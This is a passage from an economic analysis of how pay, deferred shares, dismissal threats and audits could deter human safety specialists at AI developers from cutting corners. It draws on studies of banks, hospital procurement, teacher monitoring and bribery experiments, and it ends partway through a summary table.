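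Chen told the University of Illinois News Bureau that the findings probably apply to similar businesses in which the payoff from stealing isn't too large compared with the wage premium. They may well not apply to an AI specialist. A shop assistant can steal a few hundred dollars, but a successful launch may raise the value of the specialist's shares by far more than a year's premium.

### Better pay or better people?

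All of these patterns could arise even if extra pay has no effect on anyone's behaviour. Suppose some nurses are more conscientious than others in ways that a hospital can see but a survey doesn't measure. The hospital pays them more and, because they need less watching, gives them fewer supervisors. High pay then goes with light supervision, as the efficiency wage theory predicts. Groshen and Krueger admit that they can't distinguish the two explanations. Both explanations also predict that an employer will hire supervisors up to the point where one more costs as much as it saves in wages.

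Chen and Sandino controlled for the employee characteristics they could measure, but honesty is hard to measure, and a store that pays well can choose from more applicants. Its employees may therefore have been more honest when they were hired. Cappelli and Chauvin's comparison of plants has the same weakness. This matters to an AI developer that already has a safety team. If high pay works by attracting careful people, giving the current team a raise won't make it safe to audit them less, though it might gradually help as new people join.

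A raise for people already in the job is a better test. Ghana doubled its police officers' salaries in 2010, and Jeremy Foltz and Kweku Opoku-Agyemang used records from long-distance lorry trips to study bribes at road checkpoints. After the raise, the police tried harder to collect bribes and took more money in total, relative to Ghanaian customs officers and police in Burkina Faso. Presumably they did not expect to lose their jobs over it. Higher pay can't deter anyone if the chance of dismissal is close to zero. Evidence from hospital buyers in Buenos Aires also suggests that higher pay has to be combined with audits.

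### Two meanings of a secure job

Job security could mean that a specialist expects to stay for a long time because the company rarely cuts staff and treats people well, which gives her more to lose from misconduct. It could also mean that the company finds it hard to fire her, in which case she has less to lose.

The specialist who expects to stay ten years and would need four years to find an equally good job has a stake of $500,000. If strong job protections meant the company could dismiss only half of the people it catches, her expected loss when caught would fall to $250,000, and the audit rate needed to deter her would rise from 40% to 80%. Someone who expects to stay two years and has no job protection would require the same audit rate.

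Some evidence suggests that job protection affects effort. A 2005 study by Andrea Ichino and Regina Riphahn tracked new employees at a large Italian bank during three months of probation, when the bank could easily dismiss them, and after they gained protection from dismissal. Absences rose once protection began, especially among men. Some employees may have come to work ill during probation, so the increase may not all have been shirking.

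A developer could promise not to lay off safety specialists for business reasons while keeping the right to dismiss them for proven breaches of explicit rules. Some protection against dismissal is still worth having, because auditors sometimes fault sound decisions, and a specialist who could lose her job over one disputed judgement may become too timid to make it. She also needs protection when she reports a problem or delays a launch.

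### Dismissal in the AI labour market

AI developers pay well. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's share-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee. In June 2025 Sam Altman claimed that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, replied that only a few senior people had received offers on that scale, and that the terms were more complicated than a signing bonus.

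Much of this pay reflects competition for staff, so it does little to make dismissal costly. Dismissal costs a specialist the difference between her current pay and what she could earn at the next company that would hire her. If that company is another frontier developer, the difference may be small or even negative, apart from any unvested shares she leaves behind.

The venture capital firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If people kept leaving at those rates, the average recruit would stay about nine years at Anthropic and five at OpenAI. These are rough estimates, because the companies have grown quickly and few of their staff have been there long. SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other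 way round.

In the model, high turnover weakens the threat of dismissal in two ways. People who expect to leave soon have less to lose if they are fired, and their departures create vacancies that fired workers can fill. Shapiro and Stiglitz suggest a small tax on turnover because of the second effect.

Rivals can hire very quickly. In January 2026 Mira Murati, who runs the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, announced that it had parted ways with its technology chief, Barret Zoph. OpenAI, his former employer, announced his return within about an hour. This is not clear evidence that rivals ignore misconduct, because the two sides gave different accounts of why he left. If the typical job search lasts a month and expected tenure is five years, a developer would have to pay a premium of about $6.1 million a year to give an employee a $500,000 stake in keeping the job.

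These figures mostly describe engineers and researchers who build models. Losing the job could be a more serious threat for specialists in safety testing, who may get fewer rival offers and might have to accept lower pay at a non-profit. Employees who need an employer to sponsor their visas also have more to lose, though a rival willing to hire them within a month could probably sponsor them too.

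### Does reputation make up for it?

The threat of dismissal could deter staff even when jobs are plentiful, because frontier AI is a small field in which people know one another, and few teams would want a colleague who had hidden a failed safety test. Shapiro and Stiglitz's basic model leaves this out because it assumes that all workers are identical, so employers learn nothing bad about a person from a dismissal. They acknowledge that stigma could discipline people in real labour markets.

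How much reputation adds to the specialist's stake depends largely on whether her next employer learns why she lost her job. Suppose she expects to stay ten years wherever she works. If nobody learns the reason, she finds another job in a month and her stake is $16,500. Her stake rises to $500,000 if everyone learns it, because finding a job then takes four years. If she stands to gain a $100,000 bonus and auditors notice half of faults, no audit rate can deter her unless she thinks there is at least a 38% chance that the reason will come out.

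That chance may be lower than it sounds. Companies often say little about why someone left, partly to avoid being sued. A rival that does hear the story may not know whom to believe, since the specialist can say she made a reasonable judgement under pressure. The rival may also privately like someone who gets models out on time. Reputation should work better when a specialist has broken an explicit rule and a written finding proves it.

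Misconduct by American financial advisers goes on a public record that any employer can check. In a 2019 study, Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that about half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, and that 44% of those found work in the industry again within a year. They spent longer out of work than other advisers and tended to join less reputable firms. AI developers have no such shared record, and they are competing for much scarcer skills.

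## Do deferred pay and company shares restrain staff or tempt them?

Dismissal is a weak threat to a specialist whom a rival would hire next week at the same salary, unless she would forfeit several million dollars in unpaid awards. AI developers already pay much of their staff's income in shares that vest over several years, so they may have a strong deterrent without having planned one. But shares also gain value when a successful model ships on time, which gives her a reason to approve it without proper scrutiny.

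An award vests when the employee gains an unconditional right to it. Deferral makes her wait for pay she has already earned. Losing an award before it vests is forfeiture, which bank regulators call malus. Clawback is harder, because the company has to recover money she has received and may have spent.

### Pay held back as a bond

In 1979 the economist Edward Lazear offered an explanation of why many firms pay older workers more than they produce. As Lang summarises it, workers in effect post a bond by accepting low pay at first, and the firm returns it later as higher pay. Anyone caught shirking is fired and loses the bond. The argument also explains mandatory retirement, since the firm needs a date when the high pay stops.

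Suppose a specialist's work is worth $600,000 a year for ten years. The company pays her $400,000 in each of the first five years and $800,000 in each of the last five. Ignoring interest, it owes her $1 million at the halfway point, but almost nothing in her first month or her last. Becker and Stigler's pension continues to restrain her until she leaves, because the employer pays it only then.

Employers should have less need to defer pay where work is easy to monitor. Hutchens (1987) tested this by checking whether repetitive jobs, which are easier to monitor, tended to lack pensions, mandatory retirement, long tenure and high pay for older workers. The results broadly supported Lazear's theory. Judging whether a model is safe is far from repetitive, so the theory predicts that AI developers would defer a lot of pay. They do, although probably more to retain staff than to stop them cutting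 corners.

### Why shares work in both directions

Suppose a specialist has unvested awards worth *E*, which she will forfeit if an audit catches her taking an unsafe shortcut. The shortcut raises the value of those awards by a fraction *r* and brings her other gains worth *g*, which she keeps even if caught. If caught, she also loses *K* in salary, career and reputation.

1. If nobody catches her, the shortcut makes her better off by *g* + *rE*.
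2. If an audit catches her, which happens with probability *p* × *d*, she loses the awards at their new value, (1 + *r*)*E*, and also loses *K*.
3. Audits therefore deter her if *p* × *d* × [(1 + *r*)*E* + *K*] is at least *g* + *rE*.

The lowest audit rate that works is

*p* = (*g* + *rE*) / (*d* × [(1 + *r*)*E* + *K*])

The table uses the invented numbers from the earlier example: a $100,000 bonus, $500,000 of other losses and a 50% detection rate. The holdings and their gains are also invented.

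| What she would forfeit | Effect of the shortcut on its value | Lowest audit rate that deters her |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 40% |
| $4 million of deferred cash | None | 4.4% |
| $4 million of shares | Up 0.1% | 4.6% |
| $4 million of shares | Up 2% | 7.9% |
| $20 million of shares | Up 2% | 4.8% |
| $4 million of shares | Up 30% | 45.6% |

As the shareholding grows, *g* and *K* matter less, and the required rate approaches *r* / (*d* × [1 + *r*]). When *r* is 2%, that limit is 3.9%, and no number of shares can bring the rate below it. More deferred cash, however, can bring the rate as close to zero as the company can afford. In this example, if the shortcut raises the share price by more than 25%, the required rate is higher with shares than without them.

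Few staff decisions could raise a company's share price by 2%, which would add $10 billion to the value of a $500 billion company. Classifying one incident as minor would hardly move the price, so for that decision deferred shares should restrain staff almost as well as deferred cash. The temptation is more serious for someone who can approve a flagship model or hide a test result that would delay it for months.

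Vested shares are worse than unvested ones, because an employee keeps them if she is caught. If she has $4 million of vested shares, nothing unvested and a 2% gain, the company would have to audit 72% of decisions. If she also has $4 million of unvested shares, that falls to 11.4%. People who joined early and kept their shares may therefore need more watching than recent recruits.

The risk of a scandal reduces *r* only slightly. If a shortcut adds 2% to the share price and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping out the company, the expected gain is still 1.9%. The share price also doesn't reflect harm to outsiders unless the company has to pay for it.

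A rival can weaken the deterrent by compensating a new recruit for the deferred pay she forfeited. If it replaced $3 million of the $4 million in deferred cash, the required audit rate would rise from 4.4% to 13.3%. British regulators required banks that replace a recruit's forfeited awards to let her former employer reduce the replacement awards for past misconduct. AI developers have no such agreement. Large forfeitures also give staff more reason to hide a fault, which could lower the detection rate.

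### Evidence from banks

The 2008 financial crisis gives little support to the idea that owning shares restrains executives. In a 2011 study of nearly 100 American banks, Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz found no evidence that banks did better in the crisis if their chief executives' incentives were closely aligned with shareholders' interests, and some evidence that they did worse. The chief executives mostly kept their shares and lost a great deal of money, so presumably they did not see the crash coming, and a large stake does little to prevent sincere misjudgement.

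Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann calculated in 2010 that the top executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers had received about $1.4 billion and $1 billion respectively from bonuses and share sales between 2000 and the firms' collapse in 2008. Regulators introduced deferral and clawback largely in response to cases like these.

Researchers at the Bank of England have tested such rules in the laboratory. *How do bonus cap and malus affect risk and effort choice* (Harris, Mercieca and colleagues) found that people took more risk when their bonus rose with investment gains but did not fall with losses. Malus and a bonus cap each reduced this risk-taking. But *How do bonus structures affect risk and effort choices?* (2019), a post on the Bank's staff blog, Bank Underground, reported that these effects weakened or disappeared when participants had to reach a high performance target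 to get any bonus. There was also some evidence that the cap discouraged people from searching for better projects. The participants were university students, as Jones reported, so their careers were not at stake.

In a second experiment, with 253 participants, Harris, Tanaka and Soane compared pay that depended only on a person's own results with pay that depended on beating others. Competition made people take more risk, and it made malus and the bonus cap much less effective. Participants took less risk when they could get a bonus only if their team avoided a loss. Frontier developers compete hard to release the best model, and the value of their staff's shares depends partly on who wins. Deferral might therefore restrain their staff less than it would in a business where coming first matters less.

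A 2021 study by Anya Kleymenova and İrem Tuna found that after Britain introduced pay rules for bankers, British banks contributed less to risk in the financial system as a whole, but more of their chief executives left voluntarily. Many other banking reforms began in the same period, so it is hard to attribute these changes to the pay rules alone.

Deferral may also make staff more expensive, because people want compensation for waiting. Someone who values money 10% less for each year of delay would need $1.52 in four years to make up for $1 now. *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules* used confidential pay data from six major British banks for 2014 to 2019. In a summary of their paper, Sakalauskaite and Harris (2022) report some evidence that compulsory deferral increased bankers' total pay. The bonus cap didn't reduce total pay, because banks moved money from bonuses into salaries,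 which are harder to take away.

Economic theory only partly supports the idea that deferred pay restrains staff. Thanassoulis and Tanaka, in *Bankers pay and excessive risk*, conclude that malus and clawback can lead bank managers to make better choices about risk. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*, find that moderate compulsory deferral reliably makes a manager work harder at controlling risk only if she has good enough options elsewhere. This may be because the bank has to offer a larger award to make up for the delay, which leaves her with more to lose. AI specialists have good options, so moderate deferral looks promising for them, but strict deferral rules backfire in the same model.

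### How long to hold pay back

Deferral works only if the fault comes to light before the award vests. In October 2025 the PRA, which supervises British banks, issued the policy statement *PS21/25* (2025), which cut the minimum deferral period for senior managers from seven years to four, the same as for other staff whose decisions create serious risk. A senior manager's deferred bonus can now start to vest after one year instead of three. According to the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025*, a further holding period of six to 12 months could follow the seven years under the old rules. The regulator abolished that as well.

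Banks must now defer 40% of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60% of anything above that. Under the old rules, a senior manager with a £1 million bonus had £600,000 deferred, all of which was still at risk after two years. She now has £468,000 deferred, and if it vests in equal yearly instalments, only £234,000 is still at risk after two years.

The PRA defended the change with its own analysis of how long banks take to discover bad outcomes. Banks discovered 70% of them within four years of the decision, but fewer than half within three. So with equal yearly instalments, at least three-quarters of the deferred bonus would have vested before banks discovered most of these problems. The PRA replied that banks must stop awards from vesting while they investigate someone, and can cut that person's other unvested bonuses, including those from different years. It also wanted British banks to compete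 better for staff.

Clawback can cover a longer period, at least on paper. British regulators adopted a clawback period of up to ten years, according to City AM's *Bank of England*. The article also reports a warning on the Bank's blog that badly designed clawbacks can encourage risk-taking, particularly when bonuses depend on financial results rather than on how well people manage risk. Someone who already expects to lose her bonus because of poor results has little reason to avoid further risk.

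The European Union has kept stricter rules in some respects. Since a 2019 revision, its banks have had to defer at least 40% of affected bonuses for at least four years, or five for senior managers of significant banks. The EU also limits bonuses to 100% of fixed pay, or 200% if shareholders agree. Britain abolished that limit in 2023.

A four-year deferral is far longer than the 12 weeks between the first unauthorised file at OpenAI and the Hugging Face intrusion, but it may be too short for a missed dangerous capability that nobody exploits for years. Another of the 2025 British rules might be more useful to AI developers than the exact length of the deferral. It requires banks, after a bad outcome, to also consider cutting the pay of responsible managers further up the chain. A similar rule at an AI developer would cover the person who set the deadline.

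### Bonuses for safety

Microsoft has tied executive pay to security since its 2025 financial year, which began in July 2024. Hackers had broken into its customers' email in 2023 and its own corporate email in January 2024. Quartz reported that an official review blamed a culture that "deprioritized enterprise security investments and rigorous risk management". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, promised that one-third of the individual-performance part of executives' bonuses would depend on a security review informed by an independent third party, according to ITPro's *Microsoft was slammed for its lax cyber security practices*. The company also made security part of every employee's performance review.

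Little of the pay of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, depended on security. According to Microsoft's *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025), security accounted for 10% of his $7.5 million target cash bonus, or $750,000. He scored 140% on a scale that ran to 200%, so security earned him $1.05 million. A score of zero would have cost him about 1% of his total pay, which was more than $96 million. His performance shares had a target value of $50 million, and their payout depended on growth in various kinds of revenue, adjusted for how Microsoft's share price did against other companies.

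Security was the lowest of Nadella's three operational scores, so the board did at least distinguish between them. Its published reasons mostly list Microsoft's actions, such as assigning the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to security. Nadella gave up more the year before, when he asked for a reduction because of the security failures. He received a cash bonus of $5.2 million that year, according to GeekWire's *Satya Nadella's pay tops $96M as Microsoft stock soars* (2025), about half of what he would otherwise have got.

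Nobody seems to have shown that the scheme made Microsoft safer. In July 2025, just after the first year ended, hackers used flaws in its SharePoint software to break into hundreds of organisations, but Microsoft had written much of that code long before. Nadella's total pay fell to $90.6 million in 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*, attributes the fall to weaker Xbox revenue.

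A larger safety bonus could do harm, for reasons Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom set out in 1991. They considered an employee who divides her effort between several tasks, only some of which her employer can measure. If the tasks compete for her time, a reward for the measured task means she gives up more pay for each hour she spends on the others. A specialist with a bonus for each completed evaluation will complete more evaluations and spend less time puzzling over strange transcripts. If the unmeasured work matters enough, the employer may do better to pay a fixed salary and no bonus. It can also give the measurable work to one person and the rest to another.

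In 2010 an explosion on Deepwater Horizon, a rig owned by the offshore drilling company Transocean, killed 11 people. Transocean based executives' safety bonuses on rates of injuries and potentially severe incidents, and by those measures it declared 2010 its best year ever for safety. After an outcry, the executives gave their safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families. An AI developer that rewarded staff for having few serious incidents would have a similar problem, since incident responders could lower the number by classifying more incidents as minor.

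Penalties can shift behaviour in the same way. In 2015 Lilian Chan and colleagues studied American companies that had voluntarily adopted clawback of pay when accounts were misstated. Managers manipulated the accounts less but did more to raise reported profits through business decisions that clawback did not cover, such as cutting research. The total amount of manipulation, counting both kinds, did not fall.

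### Paying risk evaluators in cash

Some people concerned about AI risk propose removing the temptation by paying risk evaluators in cash. They point out that these staff, who judge whether a model is safe to build or release, hold shares that would probably lose value if the company stopped.

One objection to paying evaluators in cash is that a warning is more convincing from someone with shares, because everyone can see that it costs her money. Colleagues may also trust her more, and be less likely to see her as a rival, if she has the same financial stake as they do. Supporters of cash answer that a company should decide in advance what it will do at each level of risk, so that the outcome doesn't depend on whether the evaluator seems loyal. That is a sensible aim, but few developers have rules so precise that evaluators don't need to persuade anyone. Even so, a less convincing warning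 from an evaluator without shares is better than no warning from one who stays silent to protect shares worth millions of dollars.

Cost is a weaker objection to paying evaluators in cash instead of shares. If share-based pay averages $1.5 million per employee, as the Wall Street Journal reported for OpenAI, replacing it with cash would cost $1.5 billion a year for 1,000 people but $75 million for 50 evaluators. The company would have to define who counts as an evaluator, which is awkward when researchers and executives also influence the judgement. People might also hesitate to move into a job with a different kind of pay. Executives who can overrule the evaluators would presumably keep their shares.

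Other suggestions include shares that pay out only if AI turns out to be safe and hugely beneficial, and large prizes for evaluators whose warnings prove correct. Prizes would exclude good people who need a salary, and someone would still have to decide which warnings were correct.

Replacing shares with cash paid every month would remove the temptation, but it would also remove the unvested award, so in the invented case the required audit rate would rise from 7.9% to 40%. With deferred cash, the rate would be 4.4%. The company could put the deferred cash in a trust, so that the evaluator would receive it even if the company failed after she blocked a release. However, the share formula covers only deliberate choices. Shares may also make an honest evaluator more optimistic without her noticing, and either kind of cash would help with that.

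### What AI developers disclose

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a rule under which staff forfeit shares for a safety breach, or the full terms on which their shares vest. Share awards at technology companies typically vest over about four years, and employees usually lose the unvested part when they leave for any reason. An employee who received $1.5 million of shares every year on those terms could have $3.75 million unvested at one time. Even without a forfeiture rule, she would risk losing all of it for a safety breach if the company were willing to fire her, but the company would have no smaller penalty for a lesser breach.

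Competition for staff is weakening this deterrent. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had scrapped the six-month wait before a new employee's first shares vest, reportedly so that recruits would take risks without fearing dismissal before they had received any shares. OpenAI has also let staff sell vested shares to investors, and after a sale the company can recover the money only through a clawback.

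Since late 2023, stock-exchange rules have required American listed companies, including Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, to recover excess bonuses from executives after correcting their accounts. The rules do not cover safety failings or specialists who are not executives. Microsoft's clawback policy for executives also covers misconduct.

A developer in California would find forfeiture easier to use than clawback. Employers there generally can't take back earned wages, but the state's Supreme Court ruled in a 2009 case against Citigroup that an employee who resigned could forfeit unvested shares. Staff might still distrust a new forfeiture rule, particularly at OpenAI, where under former exit agreements people risked losing their vested shares if they criticised the company.

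## Do audits and incentives work better together?

Specialists at a frontier developer may already stand to lose millions of dollars in unvested shares, but there is little sign that anyone audits many of their decisions. Whether the company should audit more, increase the amount at stake or do both depends on how audits and incentives affect each other. They are complements if more of one makes the other more effective, and substitutes if more of one reduces the need for the other.

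### The answer depends on the audit rate

A bigger stake adds no deterrence if audits never happen or are already frequent enough to deter everyone. Suppose the gains specialists could make from an unsafe decision are spread evenly between zero and $200,000, and auditors notice half of the faults in the decisions they examine.

| Audit rate | Share acting unsafely, $500,000 stake | Share acting unsafely, $1 million stake | Reduction from the bigger stake |
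|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | None |
| 10% | 87.5% | 75% | 12.5 points |
| 40% | 50% | 0% | 50 points |
| 80% | 0% | 0% | None |

In this invented company, audits and pay are complements as the audit rate rises from 0% to 40%, and substitutes as it rises from 40% to 80%.

If the company audits 80% of decisions with the smaller stake, it can double the stake, halve its audits and still deter everyone. Evidence that audits and incentives are complements at low audit rates therefore doesn't rule out replacing some audits with pay at high rates.

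### What a study has to vary

Researchers can separate the effects of audits and pay with a two-by-two trial, which randomly assigns people to one of the four combinations of few or many audits and low or high pay. Suppose the invented company ran one with audit rates of 10% and 40%. Higher pay alone would cut unsafe conduct by 12.5 percentage points, and more audits alone would cut it by 37.5. Together they would cut it by 87.5 points, which is 37.5 more than the sum of the separate effects, so they would be complements. If the combined effect were smaller than the sum, they would be substitutes.

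A trial comparing the whole package with no intervention would reveal only the 87.5 points. The result would look the same if the audits had produced the whole effect and the extra pay had produced none, so a manager who wanted to save money would not know which part to cut.

Two-by-two trials are rare partly because they need many participants. With four equal groups, detecting a surplus takes about four times as many participants as detecting an average effect of the same size. A safety team with a few dozen members is far too small. Researchers often ignore the surplus even when their design would let them estimate it. In a 2023 paper, Karthik Muralidharan, Mauricio Romero and Kaspar Wüthrich reviewed 27 such experiments in leading economics journals and found that researchers had left the surplus out of the main analysis in 19.

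### Hospital buyers in Buenos Aires

The best field evidence that the effect of pay depends on auditing comes from a crackdown on corruption in Buenos Aires. In 1996 the city's 33 public hospitals each bought their own supplies under a head of purchasing. Schargrodsky, Mera and Weinschelbaum (2000), in *Transparencia y rendición de cuentas en los hospitales públicos de América Latina*, studied 1,850 purchases of 15 products, such as syringes, saline and gauze, whose quality hardly varied between suppliers. For the average product, the highest price was almost five times the lowest.

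On 9 September 1996 the city's health department ordered the hospitals to report the prices they paid. From 7 October it sent them regular comparisons highlighting which hospitals had paid the most and the least for each item. Prices fell by 12% in September, before the first comparison went out, so the hospitals weren't simply learning about cheaper suppliers. Schargrodsky and colleagues think that purchasing heads feared an audit or a reprimand, but can't tell whether this made them more honest or just more diligent. Either effect would be useful at an AI developer, where cutting corners seems a more likely problem than taking bribes.

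Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003), in *The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption*, looked at the crackdown in phases. The prices hospitals paid fell by 15% during the first nine months, then rose but stayed 10% below their original level. In the first phase, when officials could expect the most auditing, paying purchasing heads more did not lower prices. In the last phase, when officials could expect a moderate amount of auditing, higher pay did lower prices, and a 10% higher salary was associated with prices at least 2% lower.

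This matches the invented table's prediction for a company that cuts auditing from 80% of decisions to 40%. Pay has no additional effect when auditing is intense, but it starts to matter when auditing eases.

The earlier study by Schargrodsky and colleagues found no significant effect of pay, but it did not split the crackdown into phases. It estimated that purchasing heads earned an average of $1,295 a month, about $371 more than they could have earned elsewhere. Schargrodsky and colleagues suspected that this premium failed to deter the purchasing heads because they saw no risk of losing it. The health department did not investigate or remove any of them on the basis of the price reports. U4's *Pay for honesty* (2008), a policy brief from an anti-corruption resource centre, reconciles the two studies by arguing that pay deters only when people think they might be caught and punished.

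That is plausible, but it doesn't fully explain the last phase. According to U4's *The impact of information and accountability on hospital procurement corruption*, the effect on prices faded in the last five months because purchasing officers noticed that nobody was punished. If so, pay should have mattered less. Perhaps they still thought punishment was possible but unlikely. Nobody measured what they expected, though, so describing the last phase as one of moderate auditing is an inference.

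Salaries were not randomly assigned either. Di Tella and Schargrodsky controlled for permanent differences between hospitals, but hospitals with well-paid purchasing heads may have had other reasons to keep prices down as the crackdown went on. The study also covered only 33 purchasing heads, so a few unusual ones could affect the result.

If higher pay caused the lower prices, we can roughly estimate how much extra pay would substitute for auditing. Prices were about 6% higher in the last phase than in the first. Assuming that each extra 10% of salary lowers prices by 2%, a raise of nearly 30% would have closed that gap. A 10% raise would have cost $130 a month, so it would have paid for itself at any hospital that spent more than $6,500 a month on these supplies. These estimates are extrapolated from a single study, but few other studies allow even rough estimates.

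U4 also reports that, surprisingly, Venezuelan hospitals that paid their purchasing managers more also paid more for supplies. Staff put the chance of detection at 31% for graft, compared with 72% for unexcused absence, and 40% of the hospitals had never investigated graft. The researchers suspected that some hospital directors were colluding with their purchasing managers to take money from the hospital through both high pay and inflated prices. Doctors missed less work where detection was more likely and, unexpectedly, where their pay was lower.

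### Teachers, cameras and attendance pay

Salaries in Buenos Aires existed before the audits, but Seva Mandir, a charity that runs one-teacher village schools in rural India, introduced a pay scheme that could not have worked without monitoring. In September 2003 it gave cameras with tamper-proof clocks to teachers at 57 randomly chosen schools. A pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day. A day counted only if the photographs were at least five hours apart and both showed at least eight children. These teachers got 500 rupees a month for up to ten days' work, plus 50 rupees for each additional day. Teachers at 56 comparison schools got a flat 1,000 rupees a month, then about $23.

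*Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2012) found that the scheme reduced teachers' absences from 42% of days to 21%. Children's test scores also rose. The two groups of teachers earned roughly the same on average, so the scheme worked by reducing teachers' pay when they were absent rather than by paying them more overall.

But this trial compared a package with no intervention. Duflo and Hanna (2005) published an early version as *Monitoring Works*, and either title fits the basic result.

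Duflo and colleagues wanted to give some schools cameras without the attendance pay, but this was not feasible, so they used a quirk in the pay formula. A teacher who had been ill and had worked only five days by the 21st could not get past ten days that month, so she earned nothing extra by turning up for the rest of it, although the camera still recorded her. When the new month began, she could earn the bonus again. Attendance among such teachers jumped at the start of the month, while attendance among teachers who had already passed ten days did not. The cameras were used in both months, so the money must have mattered.

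The jump does not show that cameras alone would have achieved nothing. To estimate their separate effect, the researchers modelled how teachers decide each day whether to work, and predicted attendance without the bonus. Their preferred version of the model predicted 12.9 days a month, the same as in the comparison schools, which suggests that the cameras had no effect by themselves. However, the simplest version predicted only 1.3 days. The researchers judged the versions partly by how well they matched the comparison schools, but a close match is evidence for a version only if cameras alone have no effect. The model also predicted fairly well what happened when Seva Mandir changed the pay formula in December 2006, but that tested only how teachers respond to money.

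An experiment in Ugandan primary schools, published by Jacobus Cilliers and colleagues in 2018, came closer to supplying the missing comparison. Head teachers reported on whether their staff were present, and in some schools teachers with a good record earned a bonus. Attendance improved when bonuses depended on the reports, but the reports alone had little effect.

Attendance pay only works with monitoring, because an employer can't pay by attendance without a record of it. But the record may not need to cover every day. Seva Mandir could have checked a random half of the days and doubled the bonus for each, though nobody tested whether that would have worked as well. Duflo and colleagues calculated that starting the bonus after 21 days and raising it to 75 rupees would have produced the same attendance for 22% less pay.

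### Nurses with "exempt days"

A similar scheme for government nurses in the same district, Udaipur, collapsed. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) describes how an outside organisation recorded whether nurses were at their rural health posts, while the government took steps to punish the worst absentees. The scheme worked extremely well at first, but after a few months the local health administration began to let nurses claim more and more "exempt days". Eighteen months after the scheme began, it was having no effect.

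Monitoring of the nurses in Udaipur continued, but recorded absences stopped having consequences. By contrast, the formula for teachers at the camera schools left local officials no room to grant favours. J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India* concludes that supervisors quickly undermine incentives if they have any discretion over how to apply them. It also reports that the number of patients did not rise even while the nurses were turning up.

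An AI developer could easily repeat this mistake by letting managers waive a required test whenever it would delay a launch. An auditor would then find a valid waiver in each file and report that everyone had followed the rules.

People with good job alternatives may be particularly hard to punish. Iqbal Dhaliwal and Rema Hanna studied fingerprint monitoring at rural health centres in the Indian state of Karnataka, where officials were supposed to deduct absences from staff leave but did so inconsistently. They reported in 2017 that nurses, pharmacists and laboratory technicians came to work more often under monitoring, but doctors did not. Doctors could earn a living in private practice, and the state struggled to fill its rural posts. An AI developer that threatens to punish a scarce specialist is in much the same position as the state.

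### Bonuses and auditors in Pakistan

The closest thing to a two-by-two field trial took place in Punjab, Pakistan. In 2021 Oriana Bandiera, Michael Best, Adnan Khan and Andrea Prat reported on 600 procurement officers who bought ordinary goods, such as paper, for public offices. Government auditors had to approve purchases before the state would pay. The researchers gave some officers more freedom from these auditors, some a performance bonus, some both and some neither. A well-known experiment in Gujarat changed incentives for the auditors, not the people they audited.

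Greater freedom alone lowered prices by 9% without reducing quality. Bonuses alone did little on average, but they worked better where the auditor approved purchases promptly instead of holding them until the end of the financial year. This is presumably because officers can't earn a bonus for a good deal if the auditor won't let them make it.

Officials in this trial did better with less oversight. But the auditors could block purchases in advance, and the officials still had to account for their spending when oversight was reduced. The result is evidence against making specialists wait for an auditor's signature on every evaluation, but much weaker evidence against examining a random sample of their decisions afterwards.

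Adnan Khan, Asim Khwaja and Benjamin Olken had earlier tested bonuses for tax collectors in the same province. In their 2016 study, they assigned 482 property tax units to one of three bonus schemes or to none. After two years, units with bonuses collected about 10% more than units without them. The simplest scheme, which rewarded revenue alone, raised collections by about 14%. The other two also took account of taxpayers' satisfaction and the accuracy of property assessments, but they did hardly any better on either measure.

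Most property owners in the bonus areas paid no more tax than before, but they reported paying higher bribes. A collector with a bonus had more to gain by taxing someone properly, so he could demand a larger bribe for not doing it. The experiment shows that a bonus can strengthen a corrupt employee's bargaining position when nobody checks his private deals. It did not vary auditing, so it can't show whether more audits would have prevented the higher bribes. At an AI developer, a reward for reporting a colleague's skipped test could give a witness similar leverage over that colleague.

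### Laboratory evidence on bonuses, fines and wages

An auditor can reward people whose work passes an audit as well as punish those whose work fails, but the inspection game suggests that rewards could backfire. In the invented case, where each audit cost the auditor $10,000 and nobody could commit to an audit rate, 20% of decisions were unsafe. If the auditor also had to pay a $5,000 bonus from her own budget whenever she found no fault, auditing would be worthwhile to her only when about 29% of decisions were unsafe. If she could instead keep a $25,000 fine from each person she caught, the share of unsafe decisions would fall to 16%.

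Daniele Nosenzo and colleagues tested this kind of prediction in the laboratory in 2014. Fines deterred people from breaking the rules. Bonuses had a much weaker effect than the theory predicted, so a company probably needn't worry that rewarding clean audits will cause much more misconduct, but it shouldn't expect such rewards to replace penalties.

Bribery experiments have tested the effect of pay more directly. In a 2013 experiment by Roel van Veldhuizen, participants playing public officials could accept a bribe for a decision that harmed a charity. Once they had some experience with the game, officials on a low wage accepted 91% of bribes, and officials on a high wage accepted 38%. The results also suggested that higher wages reduced bribe-taking only if there was some chance of detection, which fits the evidence from Buenos Aires.

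Abigail Barr, Magnus Lindelow and Pieter Serneels varied both pay and the risk of exposure in an embezzlement game with Ethiopian nursing students. Players embezzled less when they faced a higher risk of exposure, and slightly less when they were paid more. The players assigned to expose embezzlement also tried harder when the person they were watching earned more. If auditors at a real company behaved this way, raising staff pay would also increase monitoring somewhat. Friehe and colleagues found something similar when people rather than a computer chose heavier penalties.

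### Could any of these employers have audited less?

| Study | What it combined or varied | Can one separate the parts? | Could the employer have cut auditing without loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Di Tella and Schargrodsky | Phases of a crackdown; differences in salary | Partly, but neither was random | Prices rose when auditing eased, though less where pay was higher |
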